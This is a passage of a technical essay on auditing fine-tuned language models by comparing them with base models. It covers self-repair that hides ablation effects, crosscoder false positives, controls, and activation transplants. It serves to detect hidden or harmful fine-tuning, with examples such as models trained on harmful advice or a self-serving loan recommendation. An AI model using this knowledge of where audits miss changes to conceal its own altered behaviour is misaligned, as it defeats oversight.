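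Drift might even be useful. Natrajan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *Stability through plasticity*, model it as a random walk among connection weights that produce the same output. In their main model, more of these weight settings leave neurons silent or firing at their maximum rate than in between, so random drift tends to lead there. Small disturbances don't affect such neurons, which makes the network more robust. But small changes to their connections don't affect them either, which makes learning harder. The researchers propose that a separate process makes neurons responsive again when the animal has something new to learn. Networks with identical outputs can therefore respond differently to further training, as the two multiplying networks in the previous section did.

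### What carries over to language models

The condition w·d = 0 also applies to a model's activations, where an auditor can look up w instead of estimating it. But a hidden layer of a transformer has little or no null space. In Llama 2 7B, a single MLP feeds the 4,096 entries of the residual stream into 11,008 hidden units, whose incoming weights will normally span all 4,096 dimensions. Any change to the activation then reaches at least some of these units, unless it changes only the activation's length, which RMSNorm removes. The effect may still be too small to matter, or later layers may cancel it.

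With RMSNorm, adding d to the activation can also change a single readout w even when w·d = 0. For example, if the activation is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), dividing by the activation's length of 5 gives a reading of 0.6. Adding d = (0, −4) changes the activation to (3, 0), which has a length of 3, so the reading rises to 1.

Neuroscientists also know much less about behaviour than "no change in behaviour" may suggest. Rule and colleagues worked with 100 to 200 neurons per mouse and a single maze. Drift that made no difference in the maze could have affected how the mice foraged or responded to danger. In the terms used for models, such drift might be dormant. A model auditor, by contrast, can record every activation and try millions of prompts. They can also copy an activation from one model into the other, which nobody can do with two brains or with one brain at two different times.

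Auditors can also easily control a model's input. If two models receive the same text, any difference in their activations must come from their weights, apart from rounding. But if the auditor records each model's activations on that model's own replies, the two models process different words, and the auditor may mistake a difference in input for a difference in representation. The same mistake can happen in brain studies when people's eye movements change.

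We can infer little about how common harmless drift is after fine-tuning from how common it is in brains, because fine-tuning pushes the weights towards an objective. Motor learning is a closer comparison. Sun, O'Shea and colleagues (2022), in *Cortical preparatory activity indexes learned motor memories*, trained monkeys to reach against an unfamiliar force. The neural activity before each movement changed along the directions that predict the force of the hand, and these changes tracked what the monkeys had learned.

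Learning and drift can also happen together. When Driscoll and colleagues taught two of their mice additional cues, the representations of the old task kept changing from day to day at about the same rate as before. Anyone who compared the neurons only before and after this training would have attributed to it changes that were happening anyway. Fine-tuning can also produce such background changes, as the slow, noise-driven drift in the artificial-language experiment showed. An auditor can estimate their size by training a second copy of the base model for just as long on text without the new behaviour, then comparing that copy with the base model.

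## How can redundancy hide the effect of a changed component?

An auditor can test whether a changed component matters by removing it, or by restoring the base model's version, and checking whether the output changes. Even if the output stays the same, the change may still matter, because other parts of the network may have made up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair and have found it in language models of many sizes.

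### Direct effect and total effect

Ablation means removing a component's output while the model runs. Researchers replace the output with zeros, its average over many texts, or the component's output on another text (resample ablation).

A head's direct effect is the part of the correct token's score, or logit, that comes straight from the vector the head adds to the residual stream:

direct effect = c·w / s

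Here c is the head's output, w holds the final weights for the correct token, and s is the number by which the last normalisation step divides the residual stream. The total effect is the change in the score after removing the head and letting all later parts respond.

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the correct token's score. If nothing else reacted, removing the head would lower the score by 2.0. But if later parts then contribute 1.4 more than before, the score falls by only 0.6. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the difference as:

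self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect = −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4

The network has repaired 70% of the loss. An auditor who looked only at the output would estimate the head's contribution at 0.6. If the repair had been complete, the estimate would have been zero.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that asked for a fact, such as which sport a player was known for, and ablated one layer's attention or MLP at a time by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that use its output.

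In *The Hydra Effect*, removing the attention output of layer 18 from a language model made the attention in layer 20 contribute more than before. The paper names this effect after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less after an ablation. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost score after ablations in the middle layers. An earlier team had attributed such compensation to dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

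Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models. They found self-repair in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the repair more than made up for the loss, so removing the head raised the correct token's score. A figure like 70% is therefore an average that may be far off for a particular prompt.

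### Backup heads and suppression

Much of the later research uses sentences such as "When Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", which the model should complete with "Anna". The usual measure is the margin, the correct name's score minus the other name's. In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output, and eight other heads are known as their backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers. The margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

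*Copy Suppression* (2023) offers an explanation based on the heads' weights. The name movers' output keeps the backup heads from attending to the correct name, so removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to it more. The paper also describes "negative" heads that lower the score of a name the model is about to predict. Without the name movers, the negative heads attend to that name less and lower its score less.

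Backup and suppression can produce the same fall in the output. In the worked example, a backup would contribute nothing before the ablation and 1.4 after it, so the head was supplying 2.0 to the intact model's output. A suppressor would contribute −1.4 before the ablation and nothing after it, so the head's net contribution was only 0.6 and the small total effect is accurate. To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to look at what the later parts contributed before the ablation.

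Suppression can come from a few neurons. In Llama 7B, Rushing and Nanda removed one head and found that a single neuron in the last MLP, out of 11,008, often made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons involved differ between prompts. In a similar test on a small Pythia model, each neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on at most 16% of the tokens examined.

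### Rescaling and duplicated features

The last normalisation step can also repair a loss. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so this step enlarges every remaining contribution. If s is the divisor before the ablation and s′ the divisor after it, Rushing and Nanda's formula is:

change in score = (s/s′ − 1) × old score + (s/s′) × change in direct effect

With an old score of 15, a direct effect of 2.0 and a ratio s/s′ of 1.04, the score changes by 0.6 − 2.08 = −1.48, so rescaling makes up for 0.52 of the 2.0. They estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider this a rough indication because they calculated it after capping each token's value between 0 and 100%.

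Rescaling helps the prediction less than it helps the correct token's score, because it multiplies all tokens' scores by the same factor. Suppose a competing token in the example has a score of 12. Without rescaling, the correct token's lead would fall from 3 to 1. With rescaling, the scores are 13.52 and 12.48, so the lead is 1.04. Rescaling therefore adds 0.52 to the correct token's score but only 0.04 to its lead. This may be one reason why studies that measure this margin find a smaller role for rescaling.

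Duplicated features can hide the loss of one copy even if no later component compensates for it. For example, two latents, a and b, might both signal "the user is a customer" and feed a later unit that computes the smaller of 1 and a + b. If both latents equal 1, removing either one leaves the unit's output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. The latents may have no direct effect on the final scores, in which case measuring direct effects would not reveal the duplication. If the unit instead added the two latents, removing one would halve its output and the loss would be visible.

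### Is it really a repair?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is not a reaction to damage at all. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 carries no information about the answer, and −1 is the value for the opposite answer. They then measured the contribution E of later neurons and other small units:

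E = own + γλ

Ahmad and colleagues found nearly straight lines, whereas a unit that switches on only after serious damage would produce a bend. Lines fitted to three strengths predicted the results at other strengths reasonably well. Of the 81 later units tested, 52 had a reliably negative slope γ, so they contributed more to the correct answer as the signal weakened. Another 16 had a positive slope.

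The backup in the worked example could lie on such a line, with own = 1.4 and γ = −1.4. It would contribute 0 when λ is 1 and 1.4 when λ is 0, with the same response to the signal in both cases. On this account, a backup and a suppressor can have the same slope and differ only in their starting point.

The evidence covers one kind of question and one answer token, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the units for promoting or suppressing words related to truth. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task also fitted the line. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked. That figure does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because Ahmad and colleagues measured a margin and swapped a neuron's value instead of removing a head. Swapping a value need not shorten the residual stream.

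Other results also suggest that compensation depends on which signal is missing, not just on how much the network is disturbed. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads from GPT-2 small, which did similar damage but did not expose the name movers' backups. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports the same pattern in an image model, where compensation depended on what the removed block computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

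### Larger models repair less

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide the repair into its sources:

fall in margin = lost direct effect − reduced suppression − backup response − rescaling

In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads that retrieve the correct name triggered repair of 0.97. Backup supplied 0.51 of that 0.97, reduced suppression supplied 0.32, and rescaling supplied 0.14.

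They then compared six Pythia models after removing enough heads from each to reduce the direct effect by 0.5. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, recovered only about a quarter of its loss. One reason is that the small model's suppressing heads normally lower the margin by 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the large model, so the small model has more suppression to release. Most of this evidence comes from one task, but it suggests that the 70% found in Chinchilla may not apply to other models.

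Compensation can also occur when components are damaged but not completely removed. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in the smallest model to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the margin fell by only 0.54. Rounding is closer to fine-tuning than ablation is, because it alters the weights and leaves the heads working.

### Two errors in model diffing

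Redundancy can make an auditor miss a real change or count one change twice. Suppose a tool reports changes to components A and B, and the auditor restores the base model's version of each. The invented figures below show how this could affect the correct token's score.

| Restored to the base version | A and B back each other up | A and B cancel |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | −2.0 |
| B only | 0 | +2.0 |
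| Both | −2.0 | 0 |

In the middle column, each change looks inert when tested alone, but together they raise the score by 2.0. In the last column, each change looks active when tested alone, but the pair has no effect on the output. An auditor who tests the changes in the last column separately will report two findings about a model whose behaviour has not changed. The pair could still be dormant, and the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda found is a reason to test other prompts.

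Component B may also appear on the list without any change to its own weights. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to complete the name sentences with the wrong, repeated name. The average margin fell from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now raised the wrong name's score, and the negative heads switched from lowering the correct name's score to lowering the wrong one's. Chhabra and colleagues found this surprising, but a head that suppresses whichever name the model is about to predict would switch targets when the prediction changed, even if its own weights stayed the same. A tool that compares activations could report this response as a second finding. To check, the auditor can restore only the name movers and see whether the negative heads return to their old behaviour.

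### Direct effects and joint ablation

Measuring direct effects can reveal changes that self-repair hides, and one run of the model is enough to measure them for every component. If a changed head has a large direct effect and a small total effect, something is compensating for it. But the method misses components that affect the output through later layers. In Chinchilla, McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

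An auditor can also hold the suspected compensators at their original outputs while removing the component. When Gupta and colleagues did this in the smallest Pythia model, removing heads with a total direct effect of 0.80 lowered the margin by 0.73. When they removed the heads without holding the compensators fixed, the margin rose slightly.

Removing several components at once, called joint ablation, can reveal backups that removing them one at a time would miss. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and their eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless component on every measure taken from single components in the intact model.

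The difficulty is the number of combinations. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million groups of three. Gong and colleagues avoid testing most of these combinations by starting with a set of components the researcher has already chosen. They measure how much each remaining head matters with the set present and again with it removed, then rank the heads by the increase. For a single chosen head in Llama 2 7B, this would take about 2,000 runs per prompt. An auditor could start with the components that a diffing tool has flagged.

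For the name movers, this ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. It was much less reliable elsewhere, and its correlation with measured repair averaged only 0.12 across twelve tests covering four kinds of heads.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that removing more components at once can also mislead. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the name circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. With the circuit gone, the other heads pushed the model towards the wrong name. The researchers conclude that only a search through all combinations, which is impractical for current models, is guaranteed to account for such interactions.

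They also tested heads in the opposite direction, by restoring one head's normal output in a run on an altered prompt. The most important name mover had an effect of 0.29 when they removed it from a normal run and 2.58 when they restored it. Testing both ways takes little compute and can reveal a head whose removal other heads compensate for. However, restoring a single head has almost no effect if that head needs other heads to be working too.

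### Does self-repair hide the effects of fine-tuning?

Nearly all of these experiments disturb a finished model suddenly, often putting it into a state that no ordinary input would produce, whereas fine-tuning changes many components together over many steps. None of the studies tests directly whether the rest of the network hides the effects of those changes.

Some evidence suggests that redundancy could hide the effects of fine-tuning. Ahmad and colleagues found the same counteracting responses in the base versions of their chat models, so the responses predate chat training. If they are linear, they should also offset small changes. But the experiments only weakened or reversed the signal, and fine-tuning often strengthens one. Training may also make few changes that the network would mostly cancel, because such changes barely affect the loss and so receive only small gradients.

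Chhabra and colleagues come closest to testing whether redundancy hides the effect of a changed component. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 small to choose the correct name, its average margin for that name grew from 3.55 to 11.56 in three passes through the data. The name movers became stronger, and so did the negative heads that oppose them. Self-repair after removing one name mover also grew as training continued. However, they measured the amount of repair, not its share of the head's direct effect, which was also growing. They also removed the whole head rather than only the change made by fine-tuning, so the result does not show how much of that change was hidden.

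A direct test would restore one changed component at a time to its base weights and compare the change in its direct effect with the change in the model's output. Repeating the test with the later components held fixed would show how much of the difference between the two comes from compensation.

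## How often do diffing tools report differences that are not real?

Diffing tools can report a change that training never made. The best evidence on how often comes from crosscoders. Minder and colleagues tested five pairs of models and judged that between 49.5% and 98.3% of the latents that a standard crosscoder marked as exclusive to the fine-tuned model were false positives. Training the crosscoder differently reduced the share to between 0.7% and 13.4% in the three pairs where it marked any latents. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in these models, so both ranges rest on an indirect test that can be wrong.

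### The equations and the score

A crosscoder computes a strength f for each latent j from the activations of both models on the same text, h_base and h_chat:

f_j = max(0, u_j·h_base + v_j·h_chat + c_j)

It then rebuilds each activation from the directions that belong to that model:

rebuilt h_base = b_base + Σ f_j d_base,j

rebuilt h_chat = b_chat + Σ f_j d_chat,j

Training sets the vectors u, v and d and the constants b and c. The standard version, the L1 crosscoder, minimises this loss:

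loss = ½‖error_base‖ + ½‖error_chat‖ + μ Σ f_j (‖d_base,j‖ + ‖d_chat,j‖)

The errors are the differences between the real and the rebuilt activations. The last term, the L1 penalty, adds up each latent's strength multiplied by the combined length of its two directions, and μ scales the total. Without the penalty, the crosscoder could use thousands of latents for every token, and few of them would represent a single concept.

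The relative norm difference, the exclusivity score from the first section, is 0.5 if the two directions are equally long and 1 if the base direction has length zero. Minder and colleagues call latents that score at least 0.9 chat-only, those between 0.4 and 0.6 shared, and those at or below 0.1 base-only. Jiralerspong and Bricken, as well as Kassem and colleagues, instead divide one length by the sum of both. A latent with lengths 1 and 0.2 scores 0.9 on the relative norm difference but 0.83 on their version, so a cut-off of 0.9 is stricter on theirs.

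### Complete shrinkage

The L1 penalty can reduce a latent's base direction to zero even though the base model has the concept. Suppose a concept lies along the same direction in both models, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. An accurate latent would have directions of those lengths and score 0.85, which is too low to count as chat-only.

Now add the penalty. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the latent's strength be 1, measure the error as half its square, and set μ to 0.3. For each model, the crosscoder chooses the length ℓ that minimises the following, where a is the true amount:

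½(a − ℓ)² + 0.3ℓ

The best length for a direction that starts at length a is a − 0.3, or zero if that is negative. The chat direction shrinks from 1 to 0.7 and the base direction from 0.3 to 0. The score rises to 1, and the crosscoder reports the concept as unique to the chat model. The base model still contains the concept, but the crosscoder leaves this part of its activation in the reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

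The penalty adds the two lengths, which makes the effect stronger. If the directions have lengths 1 and 0.1, removing the short one reduces the penalty by 0.1μ. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one vector, √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005, removing the short one would reduce it by only about 0.005μ. Adding the lengths pushes latents towards the ends of the scale, so a histogram of the scores shows distinct groups of base-only, shared and chat-only latents. Minder and colleagues attribute these groups to the loss, but an auditor could easily mistake them for a property of the models.

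### Latent decoupling

The second flaw, latent decoupling, can occur even if both models represent a concept equally strongly. Suppose both represent "apology" by the same direction of length 1, and its strength on some text is 1. One shared latent adds μ(1 + 1) = 2μ to the loss. The crosscoder could instead use one latent for the chat model and another for the base model. Together these add μ(0 + 1) + μ(1 + 0) = 2μ and rebuild the activations equally well, so the total loss is the same. But the second solution puts one chat-only and one base-only latent on the auditor's list although nothing has changed.

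Training can favour splitting a shared concept into one latent per model when the models use the concept on partly different texts. For example, both models might represent "apology" when reading letters, while only the chat model does so when refusing a request and only the base model does so in film dialogue. An accurate description needs three latents, one for the shared use and one for each exclusive use. Two latents, one per model, achieve the same loss and free a place in the dictionary for another latent. The resulting chat-only latent correctly marks a difference on refusals, but it also activates on letters, where both models represent the concept.

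Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in Gemma 2 2B in which a chat-only and a base-only latent had almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60% of these pairs, the two latents were strongly active mainly on different texts. In those pairs, the models differed in when they used the concept, which is a real change, but the crosscoder represented it as a difference in which concepts they had. The 109 pairs can explain only a small part of the 3,176 chat-only latents. But the base model's version of a concept may be spread over several latents, which a search for matching pairs would not find.

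### Latent scaling

To check a suspicious latent, Minder and colleagues measure how much of its chat direction the base model's activations contain. They call the method latent scaling. Keeping the latent's strengths fixed, they look for the multiplier β that fits the base activations best:

β_base minimises Σ ‖β f_j(x) d_chat,j − h_base(x)‖², summing over texts x

They fit β_chat to the chat activations in the same way and take the ratio:

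ν = β_base / β_chat

If the best multiplier is 0.45 in the base model (β_base) and 0.90 in the chat model, the ratio is 0.5, so the latent is half as present in the base model as in the chat model. A ratio near 0 suggests the concept is new to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests both models share it. Even a new concept's direction will usually overlap a little with something in the base model, so β_base is seldom exactly zero, and dividing it by the chat model's multiplier shows whether it is relatively small.

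In a simple case where a concept is either absent or present in a fixed amount, β equals that amount times the share of the latent's active texts on which the concept is present. A ratio of 0.5 can therefore mean that the base model has the concept at half strength on all of those texts, or at full strength on half of them.

Fitting the same multiplier to parts of the activation shows which flaw is responsible. The error ratio detects shrinkage because it uses what the crosscoder fails to rebuild when the latent is left out. In the worked example, it would be 0.3, the concept's true proportion in the base model. The reconstruction ratio uses the rebuilt activation to detect decoupling. A high value means that other latents already supply the concept to the base model. A chat-only latent counts as truly specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio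 is below 0.5.

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed. Their error ratios reached about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios typical of shared latents. The worst-affected latents were also harder to interpret. Latents that were active more often tended to have higher error ratios (rank correlation 0.83), so an auditor using an L1 crosscoder has reason to be more suspicious of a chat-only latent that is active on much of the text.

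The same problem appeared in a smaller crosscoder that Connor Kissane and colleagues had independently trained on the same two models, with 16,384 latents instead of 73,728. It marked 265 latents as chat-only, and 17.7% of them had reconstruction ratios within the central 95% of the range for shared latents. Many also had high error ratios.

### Counting latents instead of penalising length

Minder and colleagues recommend an alternative, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents directly. For a batch of n inputs, it multiplies each latent's strength by the combined length of its directions, keeps the n × k largest results and sets the rest to zero. They used k = 100, so an input has 100 active latents on average.

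BatchTopK removes the cause of complete shrinkage because it does not penalize the length of a base direction that helps to reconstruct the activation. It also discourages decoupling, since splitting a shared latent into a pair takes up two of the available places instead of one.

On Gemma 2 2B, the BatchTopK crosscoder marked 134 latents as chat-only. The relative norm difference agreed well with latent scaling, with correlations of 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 for the error ratio. Transplanting latents from the chat model into the base model also supported the relative norm difference for the BatchTopK crosscoder, but not for the L1 crosscoder.

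The table gives the results for all five pairs. Here a latent counts as false if its scaling ratio is above 0.6. The last two rows compare a model that was already fine-tuned with a version of it trained further on a narrower subject.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: marked exclusive | L1: judged false | BatchTopK: marked exclusive | BatchTopK: judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
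| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | – |

Minder and colleagues give BatchTopK a false-positive rate of 0.0% in the last two rows, but it marked nothing there, so the rate is undefined. It may have missed the differences. In the medical pair, 13 BatchTopK latents had both ratios below 0.2, which suggests that they were specific to the medical model, yet none reached a norm score of 0.9.

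BatchTopK is also biased towards shared latents. If a shared latent would reduce the error by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive latent would reduce it by 1.0 in one, BatchTopK selects the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2. When the researchers chose the active latents separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents, but more of these were decoupled.

The figures also depend heavily on the cut-off. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, both ratios were below 0.2 for 13 latents, below 0.6 for 982, and below 0.8 for 2,970. BatchTopK did better at the stricter cut-offs, with 301 latents below 0.2 and 2,035 below 0.6. The comparison between the two methods is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

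Latent scaling can also produce both false positives and false negatives. It searches the base model only along the chat direction, so if fine-tuning rotated a concept by 90 degrees, β_base would be zero and the old concept would be classified as new. A new concept may also overlap with an old one that is present on the same texts, which raises the ratio and makes the new concept look old. Minder and colleagues note that they cannot tell a new concept from an old one that has become active on different texts.

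### Artificial data with known answers

Researchers can count errors directly when they use artificial data. Jiralerspong and Bricken created 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space. They gave 102 of these to only one of two simulated models and the rest to both. Each activation was a sum of the active concepts in varying amounts, plus a little noise. To imitate models with different designs, they applied a random linear transformation and a shift to the second model's concepts.

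The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which was also tested on these data, reserves some latents for each model before training starts. It rebuilds each model's activations from that model's reserved latents and the shared ones. A latent reserved for one model therefore has a direction of exactly zero length in the other. In an ordinary crosscoder, a zero length would be a finding, but here it is part of the design and gives no evidence that the other model lacks the concept.

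The researchers counted a concept as found if any latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Averaged over five random seeds, the new design most clearly outperformed a standard BatchTopK crosscoder at finding exclusive concepts when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with reserved latents. However, reserving latents usually raised the rate of false positives.

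Jiralerspong and Bricken defend this trade-off because later tests can remove a false positive, but nobody will test a concept the tool never reported. They also think one kind of false positive, a latent that matches no concept, may be easy to recognise in real models because it would be hard to interpret.

Whether a more sensitive tool is worth its extra false positives depends on how rare exclusive concepts are. To illustrate, we can apply invented error rates to the 102 exclusive and 1,946 shared concepts. A cautious tool that finds 60 exclusive concepts and mislabels 1% of the shared ones as exclusive returns 79 candidates, of which 76% are correct. A more sensitive tool that finds 80 and mislabels 5% returns 177, of which 45% are correct. The second tool finds 20 more exclusive concepts but also returns 78 more false positives. If exclusive concepts are even rarer in a real fine-tuned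 model, the same error rates would make a smaller share of the candidates correct.

The researchers also compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, reserving 6,553 latents for each model. Removing inactive and uninterpretable latents left 4,133 for Llama and 5,129 for Qwen. A language model picked out 602 of these as potentially important. Only five became main findings with clear effects on behaviour, including one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama.

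Many of the other latents look like false positives. Latents for hacking instructions, sexual content and attempts to bypass safety rules appeared in both models' exclusive lists. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept that some of these may be errors, but suggest that the models may instead produce the same safety behaviour through different internal mechanisms. The latents would then reflect a real difference in representation, even though both models have the concepts.

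A separate check did not settle whether the differences were real. A linear map, trained without the crosscoder, translated a latent's direction into the other model. Both models were then steered, and a language model rated how differently they behaved. Latents with the highest possible exclusivity rating included one for hiking trails in Llama and one for the Django web framework in Qwen, though both models surely know about both subjects. A high rating may therefore mean only that the map failed to translate the direction.

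### Testing a tool on identical models

Kassem and colleagues designed the Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are small and an ordinary crosscoder tends to spend its latents on what the models share. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences and add a term to the loss:

extra loss = ‖(h_ft − h_base) − Σ f_j (d_ft,j − d_base,j)‖²

Here h_ft is the fine-tuned model's activation, and the sum covers only the reserved latents. The term rewards the crosscoder for explaining the difference between the two activations. Some of the training text is replies generated by the base or fine-tuned model, which both models then process. This makes differences related to the fine-tuning more prominent.

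The ten test models covered four kinds of fine-tuning. Six had learned harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, two had learned a false fact, one had learned to hide a word while hinting at it, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. The Delta-Crosscoder found at least one latent that affected the trained behaviour in all ten. This result measures sensitivity, since every test model had a change to find.

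The paper's "method-level" false-positive rates for other tools are really miss rates, and they are not fully consistent. In one passage, a BatchTopK crosscoder with k = 200 succeeds on five models: three Qwen models with harmful advice, the hidden-word model and the one that prefers cats. A later passage lists only four successes, which raises the miss rate from 50% to 60%. The counts for the other two tools, six successes and four, are the same in both passages. With only ten models, even a perfect record leaves considerable uncertainty. If the Delta-Crosscoder missed a quarter of all such changes, it would still find ten out of ten about 6% of the time.

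The share of individual latents that had an effect is also unclear. Kassem and colleagues say that only the top latent mattered in most settings, but elsewhere they describe two working latents for the models with harmful advice and for the hidden-word model. Depending on the passage, the number that worked could be anywhere from about 10 to about 17 of the 30 tested.

Only the test on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is relevant to invented differences. Its scores ranged from 0.492 to 0.506, so a latent's two directions differed in length by at most about 3%. For one of the fine-tuned models, the paper gives the most extreme score as 52.5, which presumably means 0.525 on the scale from 0 to 1. If so, that latent's longer direction was about 11% longer than the shorter one. This difference is larger than in the identical copies, but far smaller than the differences that would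 make a latent exclusive in the other papers. Because the gap is so small, it is important to know what scores a harmless change would produce.

Testing a diffing tool on identical copies of a model does not show how often it reports false differences when the models differ, and even a seriously flawed tool can pass. The L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues starts training with the same weights for both models. If the models are identical, both halves of the crosscoder also receive the same activations, so each training step changes them in the same way. Apart from rounding, every latent would keep two equal directions and score 0.5. The crosscoder would therefore get a perfect result, despite its false-positive rates of 49.5% to 98.3%.

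### Controls that a flawed tool could fail

A stronger control compares models that differ internally but lack the kind of difference the auditor is looking for. The auditor can make such a pair by rotating the residual stream of a copy, as described earlier. This changes the activations completely, but every concept in the original still has an exact counterpart in the copy. Any latent that the tool marks as exclusive to one model must therefore be a false positive, so the auditor can identify false positives in a full-size model without relying on latent scaling. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's artificial data, the shared concepts similarly have different directions in the two simulated models.

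A rotated copy of a model could reveal decoupling, but it would be a poor test for complete shrinkage. Shrinkage makes a shared concept look exclusive to one model when the concept is present in different amounts in the two models, as happens after ordinary training. Rotation preserves length, so the amounts match and the penalty shortens both directions equally.

An auditor can estimate how many findings are unrelated to the suspected behaviour by applying the same tool to a harmless fine-tune, the control suggested earlier for measuring background drift. The control should use the same training method and learning rate as the audited model. If the tool marks 40 latents in the audited model and 25 in the control, about 25 of the 40 may come from this kind of training in general. Those differences may still be real, because training on harmless text also changes a model. The highest score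 in the control is also a more realistic threshold than the 0.506 from identical copies.

The auditor can also repeat the original fine-tuning with a different random seed, which changes the order of the training examples. Latents that appear in both runs probably reflect the training data, while those that appear in only one may be due to chance. But chance can also produce harmful changes, so an auditor of a particular model cannot dismiss a latent just because it is missing from the second run.

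Retraining a crosscoder on the same models with a different seed tests the tool's stability. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoder for Llama and Qwen three times and compared the political themes among the exclusive latents. Of the ten themes that appeared at least once, only alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs. Four themes, including American exceptionalism, appeared in two runs, and five appeared in one. A theme that is missing from some runs can still reflect a real difference. Steering with the American exceptionalism latent had a strong effect on Llama, so the run that lacked this theme probably missed a real difference.

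## What does transplanting a feature between base and fine-tuned model prove?

An auditor can test a reported difference by copying all or part of an activation from one model into the other and measuring how the output changes. Transplanting the fine-tuned model's value into the base model tests whether that value is sufficient for the new behaviour. Transplanting the base model's value into the fine-tuned model tests whether the change is necessary. The two tests can disagree, and a change that contributes to the behaviour can fail both.

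The technique extends activation patching, in which researchers normally run one model on two prompts and copy activations between the runs. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes the cross-model version, which uses two models and a single prompt. One way to score a transplant is by how much of the gap between the models it closes:

share closed = (patched − base) / (fine-tuned − base)

If the base model answers 60% of questions correctly, the fine-tuned model 80% and the patched base model 75%, the transplant has closed three quarters of the gap.

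### Four possible results

Suppose the bank's fine-tuned model recommends the bank's own loan whenever an internal score exceeds a threshold. One or more changed components each add 2 to this score in the fine-tuned model and 0 in the base model. The table shows what happens when the auditor transplants only component A.

| Changed components | Threshold | Fine-tuned A in the base model | Base A in the fine-tuned model |
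|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Score 2: recommends the loan | Score 0: stops recommending it |
| A and B | 1 | Score 2: recommends the loan | Score 2: still recommends it |
| A and B | 3 | Score 2: no recommendation | Score 2: stops recommending it |
| A, B and C | 3 | Score 2: no recommendation | Score 4: still recommends it |

If A and B can each pass the threshold alone, A is sufficient but not necessary. If both are needed to pass it, A is necessary but not sufficient. With three components and a threshold of 3, A is neither sufficient nor necessary, even though it supplies a third of the score.

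The score changes by 2 in each of these tests, so an auditor who records the score as well as the recommendation will see A's effect every time. This works because the components' effects on the score are additive, but self-repair could hide A's effect from the score too.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified network that patching in any one of several redundant components can flip a decision even though ablating any one of them does not. Part of the reason is that patching and ablation measure different quantities. An attention head might add 5.0 to a token's score in the base model and 5.2 in the fine-tuned model. Ablating the head removes all 5.2, while patching in its base-model value removes only the 0.2 that fine-tuning added, so patching is the relevant test for model diffing.

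### Where a change takes effect

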